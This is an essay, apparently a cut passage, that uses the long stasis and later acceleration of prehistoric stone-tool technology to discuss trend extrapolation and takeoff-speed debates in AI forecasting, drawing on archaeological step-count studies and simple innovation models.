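# Long technological stasis followed by acceleration: what prehistory says about forecasting AI

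## The forecasting problem that prehistory poses

Human ancestors and their extinct relatives, called hominins, made stone tools for more than three million years, and for most of that time the tools changed very little. Later, techniques began to build on one another. Within the last twelve thousand years, change sped up again, from farming through industry to spaceflight. People also cite this record in a debate about artificial intelligence (AI). Many forecasts of AI progress extend a past trend, and prehistory looks like a case where extending a long, steady trend would have produced a badly wrong forecast.

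The typical elaborate tool 700,000 years ago was the handaxe, a stone flaked on both faces to give a long cutting edge. Li, Kuman and colleagues (2017), in *The Victoria West*, date handaxes and related tools in Africa from about 1.76 million to about 200,000 years ago. An observer 700,000 years ago who had seen every tool made so far and had to forecast the next million years would have had a little over a million years of handaxes to go on, and simple extrapolation would have predicted a million more.

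That forecast did quite well on handaxes, which hominins went on making for another half a million years. A forecaster who knew nothing about causes could even have estimated the odds. If the present is no special moment in the life of a tradition that has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least x more is T/(T + x). With T at 1.06 million years, handaxes had about even odds of surviving another million years and roughly a one-in-three chance of disappearing within half a million, so their end was not very surprising. But the forecast missed the farming, cities, engines and computers that came afterwards, all within a forecast period that still has 300,000 years to run.

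### The sequence in outline

Most of the early dates below come from *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026), archaeologist Alastair Key's review of the African evidence up to the start of farming. The first dates for hafting (fixing a stone blade or point to a handle) and for symbolic objects come from *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025), which lists 103 Palaeolithic innovations. The date for farming comes from *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023) covers the recent period.

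| Approximate date | What appears | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million years ago | Oldest known flaked stone tools, at Lomekwi 3 in Kenya | Key |
| 2.9 million years ago | Oldowan: simple flakes struck from cores | Key |
| 1.76 million years ago | Acheulean: handaxes and other large cutting tools | Key |
| 900,000 years ago | Prepared cores, which the maker shapes in advance to yield a planned flake | Key |
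| 500,000 years ago | Simple hafting | Colagè and d’Errico |
| 320,000–280,000 years ago | Levallois flaking, a more developed prepared-core method | Key |
| 140,000 years ago | Ornaments made from natural objects | Colagè and d’Errico |
| 110,000 years ago | Engraved abstract marks | Colagè and d’Errico |
| 11,000 years ago | Farming | AI Impacts |
| From AD 1800 | Major inventions in rapid succession | Our World in Data |

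These dates are uncertain. Colagè and d'Errico, for example, put Levallois flaking at 400,000 years ago and the Oldowan at 2.6 million. The gaps also shorten partly because people compiling such a list can think of recent inventions more easily. Still, the contrast would remain whichever inventions were chosen. More than a million years separate the start of the Oldowan from the start of the Acheulean, while 66 years separate the Wright brothers' first flight from the Moon landing.

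Some innovation also occurred during the Acheulean. Key lists systematic bone toolmaking by 1.5 million years ago and definite use of fire by 780,000 years ago. Li and colleagues add that most known Acheulean innovations are less than a million years old. An unusually attentive observer might have noticed fire and prepared cores among the handaxes and wondered whether larger changes were coming, but forecasting agriculture from them would have been a very bold guess.

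Many researchers think the eventual change was the arrival of cumulative culture, in which people build up, over generations of social learning, know-how that no individual could invent alone. Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* gives the example of the car, which it traces from the first wheels through oxcarts to Teslas. Nobody starting from nothing would get that far in one lifetime. Plenty of other animals learn from each other, but in a cumulative culture each generation starts from the previous one's improvements and adds to them.

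The archaeologists Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault date this change to around 600,000 years ago, when the number of steps in toolmaking began to rise quickly, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). If they are right, the observer made the forecast about 100,000 years before the trend changed.

### Jumps, accelerations and thresholds

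People who call this change "sudden" may mean different things, and some of the disagreement over what it implies for AI comes from confusing these meanings.

A discontinuity is an advance well above the extrapolated trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability in every area) measures its size by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. In chess, for example, the Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another, and the best rating rose very regularly from 1984 to 2018, apart from one leap in 2008. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) estimates that the leap equalled four years of ordinary progress and attributes part of it to faster computers that the association introduced at the same time.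 The *Likelihood* page dates the jump to 2007 and puts it at a bit over five years, which suggests how much the estimate depends on judgement about the trend line. Both figures are below the ten years that AI Impacts treats as large, and it found jumps of that size to be rare.

This measure is unreliable when the earlier trend is flat. If a technology has not improved for a million years, any improvement equals infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts therefore sets aside metrics that start at zero, since the first scooter of a new brand would otherwise count as an infinite leap. Much of the Stone Age comes close to the same problem, so the end of the stasis may count as a "huge discontinuity" more because so little happened before it than because so much happened next.

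An acceleration is a rise in the growth rate, and it can happen without a jump. Suppose a quantity doubles in 1,000 years, then in 500, then in 250, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The curve has no break, yet the first ten doublings take just under 2,000 years, compared with 10,000 at a steady rate. AI Impacts describes the feared feedback loop of AI improving AI as this kind of acceleration. Strictly, it is not a discontinuity, though the difference might not matter much to people living through it.

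In a threshold explanation, progress stays slow until some quantity that drives it passes a critical value, after which the system behaves differently. The standard example is a nuclear pile, where each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split more atoms. If k is the average number of further splits that each split causes, then at k = 0.99 every chain reaction dies out, while at k = 1.01 the reaction grows by 1 percent a round and doubles in about 70 rounds. Crossing k = 1 completely changes the system's long-run fate, but the output does not jump at that point and only begins to grow slowly instead of shrinking.

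Suppose that know-how worked like this, with one round per human generation of 25 years. The stock would take about 1,700 years to double, too slowly for anyone to notice in their lifetime, but in 10,000 years it would grow more than fiftyfold. An archaeologist who could date finds only to the nearest 10,000 years would see a flat line followed by a sudden rise. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how an outcome can change smoothly even when its cause crosses a threshold, and how a coarse record can make that smooth change look like a jump.

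Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to end in catastrophe, draws a different lesson from the pile. He debated the point in writing in 2021 with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects more gradual change. Yudkowsky grants that an almost-critical pile existed before the first critical one, but only about an hour before, and earlier nuclear systems produced little net power. On this view, a precursor with 95 percent of the technology may have less than 10 percent of the effect, so gradual changes in design don't guarantee gradual changes in results. That seems right, but it shows only that a threshold *can* produce an abrupt outcome. Whether one does depends on how fast the process repeats and how far the cause has moved past the critical value by the time anyone looks again.

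### Takeoff speed and the doubling test

Debates about how suddenly AI will change the world usually concern takeoff speed, which is how fast the world changes as AI's effects grow from modest to very large. The presentation *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguishes how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its impact on the world grows. These speeds can differ, for instance if a capable system sits unused while regulators deliberate.

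The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration: decades or centuries for slow, months or years for moderate, and minutes to days for fast. In 2018, Christiano proposed a test based on economic output instead. Takeoff is "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. The same ratio applies at other scales, so an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

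"Slow" is an odd word for what Christiano calls a slow takeoff, which would be faster than any growth the world economy has ever seen. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, while at a more familiar 3 percent, doubling takes about 23 years. A one-year doubling might soon follow, and the takeoff would count as moderate on Bostrom's timescale. The post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point with Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

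AI Impacts applied the test to estimates of past world output, looking for any doubling that came without an earlier doubling in four times the period or less. It found two apparent cases, neither of them the industrial revolution. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. A second such doubling probably occurred between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of farming. A "fast" takeoff by Christiano's definition may therefore have a precedent, though the evidence is thin because output figures for such early dates are sparse and partly guesswork. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

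A takeoff can also fail the test without a jump in the technology. A calculation in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* treats AI as a perfect substitute for human work, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output is 1 and AI output triples every year. The total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was only about 0.01, so the total had grown from about 1 to 2. A little human growth makes that a full doubling, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling takes the total from 1.5 to 3, and the total rose by only about half in the four years before it. That takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output grew at a constant rate throughout.

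Yudkowsky objects that the test measures the wrong thing. He expects world output to stay roughly on trend until an AI powerful enough to bypass the economy's bottlenecks abruptly ends the trend. This is a fair objection to relying on output as an early warning, but the test is still usable as a definition.

### The question in two parts

What the 700,000-year-old forecast means for AI depends on two separate issues. The first is whether the prehistoric case shows that trend extrapolation fails. A single enormous miss cannot settle that, because successful forecasts count too. If observers at every hundred-thousand-year mark from 1.7 million to 700,000 years ago had each forecast the next hundred thousand years, "more of the same" would have done well nearly every time. The answer also depends on which trend is extrapolated, because the kinds of tool in use, the steps needed to make them,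 the number of people and the size of the economy did not all turn upward together.

It is also unclear whether the prehistoric case resembles AI closely enough to matter. The observer saw a nearly flat trend, while an AI forecaster sees a steep one that developers are deliberately pushing up. Some writers connect the two cases by comparing humans with chimpanzees, arguing that a small change in brains brought a vast change in power. AI may also still lack something that would do for it what cumulative culture did for hominins, in which case today's steep trend could be the slow part. But if nothing of that kind lies ahead, or if AI systems already got most of the benefit by learning from human writing, the observer's mistake could be real and still have very little bearing on AI.

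## What the stone-tool record shows, and what it hides

The 700,000-year-old forecast is informative about trends only if the trend really was flat and later turned upward. Much of the usual case for flatness relies on the names of traditions, which are a poor measure of change. Archaeologists drew the boundaries of the Oldowan and the Acheulean without a standard rule, and a tradition defined by its handaxes will look static for as long as anyone makes handaxes. Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, compares this to a biology in which each school has its own unstated definition of a species. Counting would be a better way to measure change, but the result depends on what one counts.

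### Counting the steps in a tool

In *Measuring the complexity of lithic technology*, Perreault and colleagues (2013) proposed that archaeologists count procedural units, which are manufacturing steps that do not overlap and that each add something distinct to the finished tool. *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* (Paige and Perreault, 2023) lists 33 of them, including turning the core, heating the stone so that it flakes more easily, and pressing flakes off instead of striking them. A coder reads an archaeologist's description of the tools from a site and marks each step as present or absent. A step counts once no matter how often the toolmaker repeated it, so the score measures how many techniques someone combined, not the time or skill the work took.

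In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) used this method to estimate when hominins came to depend on cumulative culture. According to ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million*, they compared 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites in Africa, Eurasia, Greenland, Oceania, the Americas and Sahul (Australia and New Guinea, joined when seas were lower). The oldest sequence, from Lomekwi 3, has two steps in Paige's coding: setting a stone on an anvil and hitting it with a hammer. A blade technology from Finland, about 10,000 years old, has 19 steps according to both Paige and Scientific American, though ASU News gives 18 as the maximum for the whole study. Its makers prepared the core from several sides, may have shaped the core's back to fit a holding device, and probably used hard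 hammers, soft hammers, punches and pressure to remove the blades.

To interpret these scores, Paige and Perreault needed to know how many steps a toolmaker could reach without inheriting generations of improvements. They looked at other primates, novices and random flaking. Chimpanzees in Taï National Park, Côte d'Ivoire, crack nuts with a hammer and an anvil, which counts as two steps. Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, Republic of Congo, use six steps to make and maintain a brush for fishing termites out of a mound. They strip the leaves from a stem, clip it to length, split it, fray one end by pulling it through their teeth, separate the fibres by biting, and later straighten the worn brush by pulling it through a closed fist.

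The data on novices came from experiments such as Snyder, Reeves and Tennie's *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* (2022), in which 25 people who knew nothing about knapping, the craft of flaking stone, all found a technique on their own. The data on random flaking came from Moore and Perston's *Experimental Insights into the Cognitive Significance of Early Stone Tools* (2016), in which a knapper struck flakes from randomly chosen spots on a core, with no plan for its final shape. Some of the results still looked like handaxes and others like prepared cores. Paige scores the longest of these accidental sequences at five steps.

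The baselines range from one to six steps. The sequences that hominins used between 3.3 and 1.8 million years ago had two to four steps, within that range. Between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago they had four to seven, at most one step more than the baselines. After that they had five to 18. Paige and Perreault found that tools became significantly more complex than the baselines only after about 600,000 years ago, and concluded that hominins relied on cumulative culture by then at the latest.

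The baselines are debatable. The few young chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle that master the whole termite-fishing routine take between four and ten years to do it, so chimpanzees may have a limited form of cumulative culture. If they do, six steps is too high a baseline, and hominins passed the correct one earlier. The random-flaking experiment also assumes somebody who can strike a core competently, a skill early hominins may have had to learn from each other. On the other hand, the novices had only the length of an experiment to make discoveries, and a hominin who flaked stone for a lifetime might have discovered more alone.

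Small differences in the baseline matter because tools from the middle period score almost exactly at it. In Paige's dissertation, which contains an earlier version of the analysis with 56 sequences, cores from Nyabusosi in Uganda, about 1.8 million years old, score seven steps, one more than the termite brush. Paige inferred that hominins by that time either had cumulative culture or depended on skills that would have strongly favoured its evolution. The 2024 paper uses much the same kind of data but puts the change 1.2 million years later, because it dates the change to when toolmaking sequences significantly exceed the baselines, not to when the first one does.

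A single core made in seven steps is weak evidence for a way of life, especially when coding one technique differently could remove the difference. But a test that requires a clear statistical difference will tend to miss the start of anything that was rare or local at first.

### Innovation during the Acheulean

Some Acheulean toolmakers began doing something new long before 600,000 years ago. Li and colleagues studied 30 prepared cores, of a type called Victoria West, from Canteen Kopje in the South African interior. They accept an age of 800,000 to 1.1 million years, based on comparison with a nearby site. Preliminary direct dating gives about a million years. The maker flaked both faces of a large stone until one was nearly flat and the other steeply domed, then struck a single big flake off the flat face. This flake was about as large as the site's finished handaxes, so it could be shaped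 into one.

Moore and Perston got something resembling prepared cores by random flaking, but the cores that Li and colleagues studied were probably not accidents. The final blow came from the upper left on nearly all of them, and they averaged about 24 earlier flake scars on the two faces combined. Chance might produce one core like that, but it is unlikely to produce a series of them.

Victoria West flaking was still a modest innovation by later standards. Victoria West cores make up only 8 percent of the excavated cores, and their makers always used the same rock and the same basic method. Archaeologists disagree about whether the method was the ancestor of Levallois flaking or an unrelated invention, but at least 400,000 years separate the two. An observer at the time who predicted that people would make prepared cores in the future would have been right, but would have had no way of guessing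 how long it would take.

Other late Acheulean innovations fit Paige and Perreault's date fairly well. Toolmakers were producing blades, which are long, narrow flakes, by about 500,000 years ago in the Kapthurin Formation in Kenya and at Kathu Pan 1 in South Africa. Some stone points from Kathu Pan 1 may have tipped spears, which would have required people to prepare several parts separately and then join them. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* counts such tools among the earliest evidence for cumulative culture, in the Middle Pleistocene (roughly 750,000 to 125,000 years ago). These finds weaken the idea that the Acheulean was static to the end, but they are much weaker evidence against stasis during its first million years.

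Handaxes changed as well. Corbey, Jagich and colleagues (2016) doubt that hominins acquired the form purely by copying one another, but they note in *The acheulean handaxe* that handaxes generally became smaller, thinner and more standardised, and in some studies more symmetrical. Counting the steps needed to make a tool misses most of this, because a finer handaxe made with the same techniques gets the same score. These changes were an improvement of a kind, but they happened extremely slowly, over about a million and a half years.

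A steady average can also hide losses in particular places. *Regional extinction(s) but continental persistence in European Acheulean culture* (Key, 2024) examines the gaps in time between 82 dated handaxe sites in Europe. It tests whether a gap is surprisingly long given the spacing of the five or ten sites on one side of it. If it is, the people who knew how to make handaxes may have died out or left, and others may have brought the skill back later.

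Key examined 239 gaps in five overlapping groupings of sites, and 18 passed the test. That is not many more than the 12 or so that would pass by chance at the usual 5 percent level if nobody had ever lost the skill. Key regards five of the absences as reliable. Four are in northern Europe and coincide with glacial periods, which gives them an obvious cause. The fifth is in Iberia, between about 850,000 and 500,000 years ago.

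For Europe as a whole, Key found no clear break. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, similarly found no gap in the African Oldowan long enough to suggest that hominins had forgotten how to make stone tools. These tests can detect only absences that are long compared with the usual time between known sites. Where known sites are 30,000 years apart, a skill could disappear for 10,000 years without leaving a detectable gap. The long Acheulean stasis might therefore be partly the result of small gains and losses that cancelled out, rather than a lack of invention.

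### Was there a late revolution?

Many archaeologists used to place the decisive change much later. Richard Klein argued for a biological threshold about 50,000 years ago, when a genetic change in the brain gave people who already looked modern the capacity for fully modern behaviour. Art, ornaments, bone tools and fast-changing toolkits followed. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks replied in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000) that the change seemed sudden largely because of the European record, since modern humans reached Europe late and brought these tools and behaviours with them. In Africa, McBrearty and Brooks argued, people had developed the same tools and behaviours piece by piece, in different regions, over some 200,000 years or more.

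The dates now support McBrearty and Brooks on the individual components of modern behaviour. Half a million years ago, toolmakers were already striking blades, which once counted as a sign of modern behaviour. Colagè and d'Errico's dates for ornaments and engraved marks are also tens of thousands of years too early for Klein's proposed mutation. Paige's data include microliths, very small blunted stone tools, from Twin Rivers in Zambia about 200,000 years ago.

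Klein's side can answer that scattered early examples don't amount to a way of life, and that the markers of modern behavior persist together only after 50,000 years ago. The argument has some merit, because some of the early markers came and went. In southern Africa, people of the Howiesons Poort tradition made small blunted blades that could be fitted into handles. Their successors largely gave these up about 60,000 years ago, and such tools became common in the region again only tens of thousands of years later. An observer who expected steady progress from the Howiesons Poort onward would have been wrong.

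But the disappearances are also a problem for Klein. If people already had the necessary brains when they first used these techniques, a new mutation cannot explain why the techniques came back. Something else, perhaps the number of people or their living conditions, must have determined whether a technique lasted. A biological change may still have mattered too, since a capacity can go unused for a long time.

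A mutation 50,000 years ago would have come long after the Neanderthal and modern human lineages separated, so Paige's comparison of the two also helps test that idea. Neanderthals and their close relatives used sequences of nine to 13 steps, with a median of 10.5, while modern humans before farming used seven to 15, with a median of 10. This comparison includes only 17 sequences. A larger one, of 122 sites, counts the kinds of tool at each site, and the median is 8 for modern humans and 6.5 for the Neanderthal group. Paige calls both differences insignificant, although the dissertation reports a p-value of 0.02 for the second, which most researchers would treat as significant. Modern humans may have had somewhat more varied toolkits, but neither comparison suggests that a new kind of mind appeared.

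### Lost wood and mixed layers

Stone survives far better than wood, hide or fibre, so archaeologists know early technology mainly from stone tools. The oldest wooden spears come from Schöningen in Germany and Clacton-on-Sea in England, where waterlogged ground kept out the oxygen that lets wood rot. At Gantangqing in southwestern China, excavators reported in 2025 that 35 wooden tools about 300,000 years old, including digging sticks, had also survived in wet sediment. Paige thinks comparable deposits from this period probably don't exist outside the higher latitudes, so nobody can say whether hominins in Africa made wooden tools much earlier. Alex Mesoudi, a researcher on cultural evolution, told Scientific American that hominins may have made ropes, nets or wooden structures more than 600,000 years ago that left no trace.

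Chimpanzees show how much a record of stone tools alone could miss. Their most elaborate tool in Paige and Perreault's comparison is a termite brush made from a plant, scored at six steps. An archaeologist who found only their stones would see nutcracking, scored at two. Paige and Perreault judge hominins' stone tools against a standard that includes plant tools, which makes a late date for cumulative culture more likely. Still, it seems hard to believe that the loss of wooden tools hides an acceleration anywhere near as large as the later one. Hominins whose wooden technology was improving rapidly would presumably have wanted better stone tools to work the wood, but stone tools barely improved for about a million years.

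Mixed layers can also hide periods of unusual skill. Soil may build up so slowly that a single layer holds the rubbish of many generations, and archaeologists usually have to treat it as one collection. Suppose a layer took 50,000 years to form, and people used an elaborate 14-step technique for 5,000 of those years and a simple 6-step one for the rest. If they dropped objects at a steady rate, the elaborate technique would account for a tenth of the collection and raise the average from 6 steps to only 6.8. Two hundred generations of skilled work would look like a slight improvement, or like the work of a few gifted individuals.

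That ambiguity applies to the Victoria West cores. Li and colleagues suggest that the cores are rare because few individuals made them. In principle, whole groups could also have made them for a short part of the time the gravel took to build up, and the proportion of cores alone is not enough to tell which happened.

Mixing can hide short bursts from researchers who study averages. Paige points out that it can also exaggerate complexity when researchers list the techniques present in a layer. If two groups camped at the same spot 20,000 years apart, and each used eight techniques, five of them shared, the layer would appear to contain a single toolkit with 11 techniques. Coding single toolmaking sequences, as Paige and Perreault did in 2024, reduces this error but cannot remove it, because archaeologists reconstruct a sequence from pieces that different people may have left.

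### Slow change over long intervals

Measured rates of change also depend on the time between measurements. Perreault (2012) found that change in the archaeological record appears slower when measured over longer intervals. This happens whenever change goes back and forth, because reversals between the two dates cancel out earlier changes.

Suppose that the typical length of a handaxe randomly drifts up or down by 1 percent each generation, and that a generation lasts 25 years. The typical net change grows with the square root of the number of generations. After a century, or four generations, it is 2 percent. After 10,000 years, or 400 generations, it is about 20 percent, or 0.2 percent per century. The measured rate is ten times lower over the longer interval, even though the toolmakers behaved the same way throughout.

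Early sites are much further apart in time than recent ones, and their dates are less precise. Comparing the rate of change between two Acheulean sites with the rate between two medieval towns will show an acceleration even if none occurred. A fair comparison uses intervals of equal length, which for early prehistory have to be very long.

This correction matters a good deal for claims about how fast early hominins changed their habits from one century to the next, but less for claims about accumulation. Back-and-forth changes cancel out over long intervals, but improvements that build on each other do not, and a million years is long enough for even slow ones to become visible. If Acheulean toolmakers had added one lasting step every 100,000 years, their longest sequences would have gained about ten steps between 1.8 million and 800,000 years ago, but in Paige's data they gained none.

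### Where the break falls

The upturn may also reflect uneven sampling. Paige's 56 sequences include only 12 from before 770,000 years ago and 44 from after it, although the earlier period lasted more than three times as long. The later period therefore has about 12 times as many sequences per million years, which makes rare traditions more likely to appear in the sample. If one tradition in 20 had always used very long sequences, a sample of 12 would miss them all slightly more than half the time, whereas a sample of 44 would include at least one about 90 percent of the time. The longest sequence in the sample would then probably be longer in the later period even if hominins had not changed what they did.

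However, sample size cannot explain why the median sequence grew from five steps in the early group to ten between 770,000 and 12,000 years ago, because a larger sample does not systematically raise the median. If half of all early sequences had had ten steps or more, the chance of drawing 12 with fewer than ten steps each would be one in 4,096. Toolmaking did change, unless the coding or the surviving sites are badly unrepresentative.

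The records are uneven. In 2017, *Complexity and technological evolution* argued that no existing dataset could properly test the common belief that technology grows more complex. Paige and Perreault have since supplied a much larger dataset, but it has large geographical gaps, including South America, West Africa and most of Asia. They also warn that archaeologists describing Acheulean sites tend to write about the handaxes and neglect the cruder cores. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank*, a study of Jaljulia in Israel, suggests that some of the apparent variety in prepared cores between sites comes from research groups using different terms.

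Paige tried to date the upturn statistically by dividing prehistory into blocks of 100,000 years and counting how many steps each block added to the longest sequence so far. Paige then assumed that steps arrived at one average rate up to some date and at another afterwards, and estimated which dates fit best. With the raw data, there was a 90 percent probability that the rate changed between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago.

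Next, Paige created 5,000 artificial versions of the data with random errors in the ages and step counts. The plausible dates now stretched back to 2.7 million years ago, with a second cluster near the start of the Oldowan. When Paige also thinned out the recent sites until they were as sparse as the early ones, the range covered almost the entire record, although the most probable dates still lay within the last million years.

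This exercise cannot show that the change was sudden, either. The method assumes a single switch from one rate to another, so it will produce a most likely date for the switch even if progress sped up smoothly. The result could therefore fit either a threshold explanation or a gradualist one.

Other measures give other dates. Paige also counted how many of 21 kinds of tool and core were present at each of 1,195 sites. Random flaking yields five kinds, and hominins exceeded that by about 1.8 million years ago. The highest count stayed at eight from about 1.25 million years ago until about 500,000 years ago, when one site had 12. It peaked at 17 about 200,000 years ago. No farming-era site in the sample exceeds that, so this measure of stone tools misses the sharpest acceleration. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* (2026) uses recordings of two expert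 knappers to measure how toolmakers nest smaller actions within larger ones. By that standard, Acheulean toolmaking is more complex than Oldowan, which would date an increase in complexity to 1.76 million years ago.

| What one measures | When it changes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First toolmaking sequence longer than any baseline | 1.8 million years ago | Paige |
| More kinds of tool than random flaking yields | 1.8 million years ago | Paige |
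| First prepared cores | 1.1 million–800,000 years ago | Li and colleagues |
| Sequences significantly longer than the baselines | 600,000 years ago | Paige and Perreault |
| Faster growth in the longest sequence, raw data | 740,000–40,000 years ago | Paige |
| Faster growth in kinds of tool, raw data | Any time from 3.5 million years ago to the present | Paige |

With these qualifications, the stasis is narrower than the popular version but still very long. Hominins did not do exactly the same thing everywhere for a million years, and some evidence of what they did has rotted away or been lost in mixed layers. Yet the longest stone toolmaking sequence in Paige's sample stayed at seven steps from about 1.8 million years ago until some time after 770,000 years ago. An observer 700,000 years ago who counted steps instead of naming traditions might well have made the same forecast, with better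 evidence.

What that forecast missed depends on which date is right. If cumulative culture began about 600,000 years ago, it had not yet started when the observer made the forecast, and even close study of the toolmaking trend would not have revealed it. If it began 1.8 million years ago, it had already been running for over a million years and had produced very little that we can now see in stone. The earlier date fits a gradualist explanation better, and it would mean that the crucial ingredient can be present for a very long time before it is visible in the trend.

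## Models that produce a long flat stretch and then a rise

Simple mathematical models show several ways in which cumulative culture could have continued for a million years with almost no effect on stone tools. In gradualist models, a single process follows fixed rules, and its own output speeds it up until growth takes off. A forecaster might be able to predict that rise from the trend itself. If the rise instead depends on crossing a threshold, the forecaster would have to measure the quantity that must cross it, such as the number of learners.

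### Combining old tools into new ones

People usually make new tools out of existing ones. Nobody can haft a spear, for example, without already having points, shafts and bindings. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, start from an equation for this process, in which M(t) is the number of kinds of tool that exist at time t:

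M(t + 1) = M(t) + Σ αᵢ × C(M(t), i)

Here C(M, i) is the number of sets of i items one can pick from M items, and αᵢ is the chance per unit of time that any one such set leads to a new item. The sum includes sets of every size, from single items, which somebody might modify, up to the whole toolkit.

The number of sets grows very fast, from 1,023 with ten items to more than a million with 20. In Steel and colleagues' main example, αᵢ is 0.01 to the power i, so in each time unit a single item has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to something new, a pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and a set of three has a 1 in a million chance. With these values the sum simplifies to 1.01 to the power M, minus 1.

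Suppose the toolkit starts with ten items. Single items contribute 0.1 new items per time unit, and the 45 possible pairs contribute only 0.0045. The total is about 0.105, so the eleventh item takes nearly ten time units to appear. At 200 items, single items contribute 2, the 19,900 pairs contribute almost another 2, and larger sets contribute about 2.3. A new item now appears about every 0.16 time units. Under the same rules, combinations contribute very little at the start but most of the new items later.

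| Kinds of tool | New kinds per time unit | Average time taken to reach this number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 67 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 147 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 195 |
| 200 | 6.3 | 227 |
| 500 | 144 | 241 |

The number of items becomes infinite after about 241.7 time units on average. Real toolkits can't do that, so the model must fail before then. But the long slow start does not depend on the number becoming infinite. Steel and colleagues' simulations, which allowed combinations of at most four items and stopped at 5,000 items, took about 250 time units.

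If we stretch the example over the 3.3 million years since the oldest known stone tools, each time unit lasts about 13,700 years. The toolkit passes 100 kinds of tool about 640,000 years ago and 500 kinds about 10,000 years ago. These dates are close to the proposed start of cumulative culture and the start of farming only by coincidence, since the parameters are illustrative. But the example does show that a careful forecaster could be badly wrong. An observer 700,000 years ago would have seen about 93 kinds of tool, with the number growing by about 1.6 percent per time unit. Extending that growth to the present would have given about 215 kinds, less than half the number the toolkit had reached 10,000 years ago.

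However, the same observer would also have seen the toolkit grow slowly over the previous million years, from about 35 kinds of tool to 93, rather than stay the same. In Paige's data, neither the longest toolmaking sequence nor the number of kinds of stone tool grew like that. The number of kinds of perishable tool might have, but nobody can check.

Adding losses makes the growth curve flatter. Steel and colleagues also ran the model with a 1 percent chance per time unit that any given item disappears. A toolkit of ten items then gains 0.105 items per time unit and loses 0.1 on average, so it barely grows and its fate depends heavily on chance. Of ten simulated toolkits, seven eventually exploded and three died out. Toolkits that reached about 100 items exploded soon afterward, but smaller ones could still either explode or die out.

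Doubling the loss rate to 2 percent creates something very like a threshold. Losses exceed gains until the toolkit has about 127 items, so a smaller toolkit tends to shrink. Hominins would not have lost everything, since even novices can rediscover simple flaking, but their toolkit could have stayed small for a very long time until luck or better memory carried it past that number. The distinction between gradualist and threshold explanations is therefore less sharp than it first seems, because forgetting can give a smooth feedback process a threshold.

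### Waiting for a leap, or losing as much as one gains

*Game-Changing Innovations* (Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman, 2016) offers two further explanations of stasis. In its simulations, each person has a small chance in each time step of making a "lucky leap", a large innovation that makes a set of related tools useful. Tools also disappear at random, and when a leap disappears, the tools that depend on it go too. One kind of stasis is the wait for the next leap.

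The other kind is a balance between gains and losses. The number of leaps per time step is proportional to the population, N. Each tool's risk of disappearing is inversely proportional to N, because in a larger population more people know how to make it. Gains and losses therefore balance at a number of leaps proportional to N squared, so doubling the population quadruples that number. For tools that combine earlier leaps, the number is proportional to N to the fourth power, so doubling the population multiplies it by sixteen. In one simulation with 20 people, the total settled at around 480 tools. People kept inventing and forgetting tools, but an archaeologist who counted only the total would have seen little change.

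Some innovations change how many innovations a population can sustain. A better way of getting food can support more people, and writing can make knowledge harder to lose. In the model by Kolodny and colleagues, each food innovation multiplies the population by between 1.2 and 1.6. At the midpoint of 1.4, one such innovation almost doubles the number of leaps the population can sustain. Three multiply that number by about 7.5, and ten by more than 800. On a graph with a linear scale, the early increases would look flat beside the later ones.

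This growth is rapid, but it is not acceleration in the strict sense. In the simulation, innovations that raise the population arrive at the same average rate however many people there are, so the average doubling time stays the same. Kolodny and colleagues suggest that in reality these innovations may have become more frequent as population and culture grew, which is plausible, but they did not simulate it. They point to the shortening of the main archaeological periods, from about three million years for the Lower Palaeolithic to about 250,000 for the Middle and 40,000 for the Upper.

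Kolodny and colleagues report two runs of their model with identical settings. In one, the innovations that raised the population happened to come far apart, and the toolkit grew in clear steps with plateaus between them. In the other, they came closer together, and the growth looked smooth. A stepped curve is therefore weak evidence for a special cause at each step. Kolodny and colleagues argue that it is particularly weak evidence for a change in the brain, such as the mutation that Klein proposed.

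If stasis is a wait for a rare random event, its length so far doesn't help predict when it will end. If such events happen on average once every 500,000 years, the chance of one in the next 100,000 years is about 18 percent, whether the last one was yesterday or a million years ago. An observer who doesn't know the rate can infer from a long wait that these events are probably rare, but not that the next one is close.

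### When local groups keep dying out

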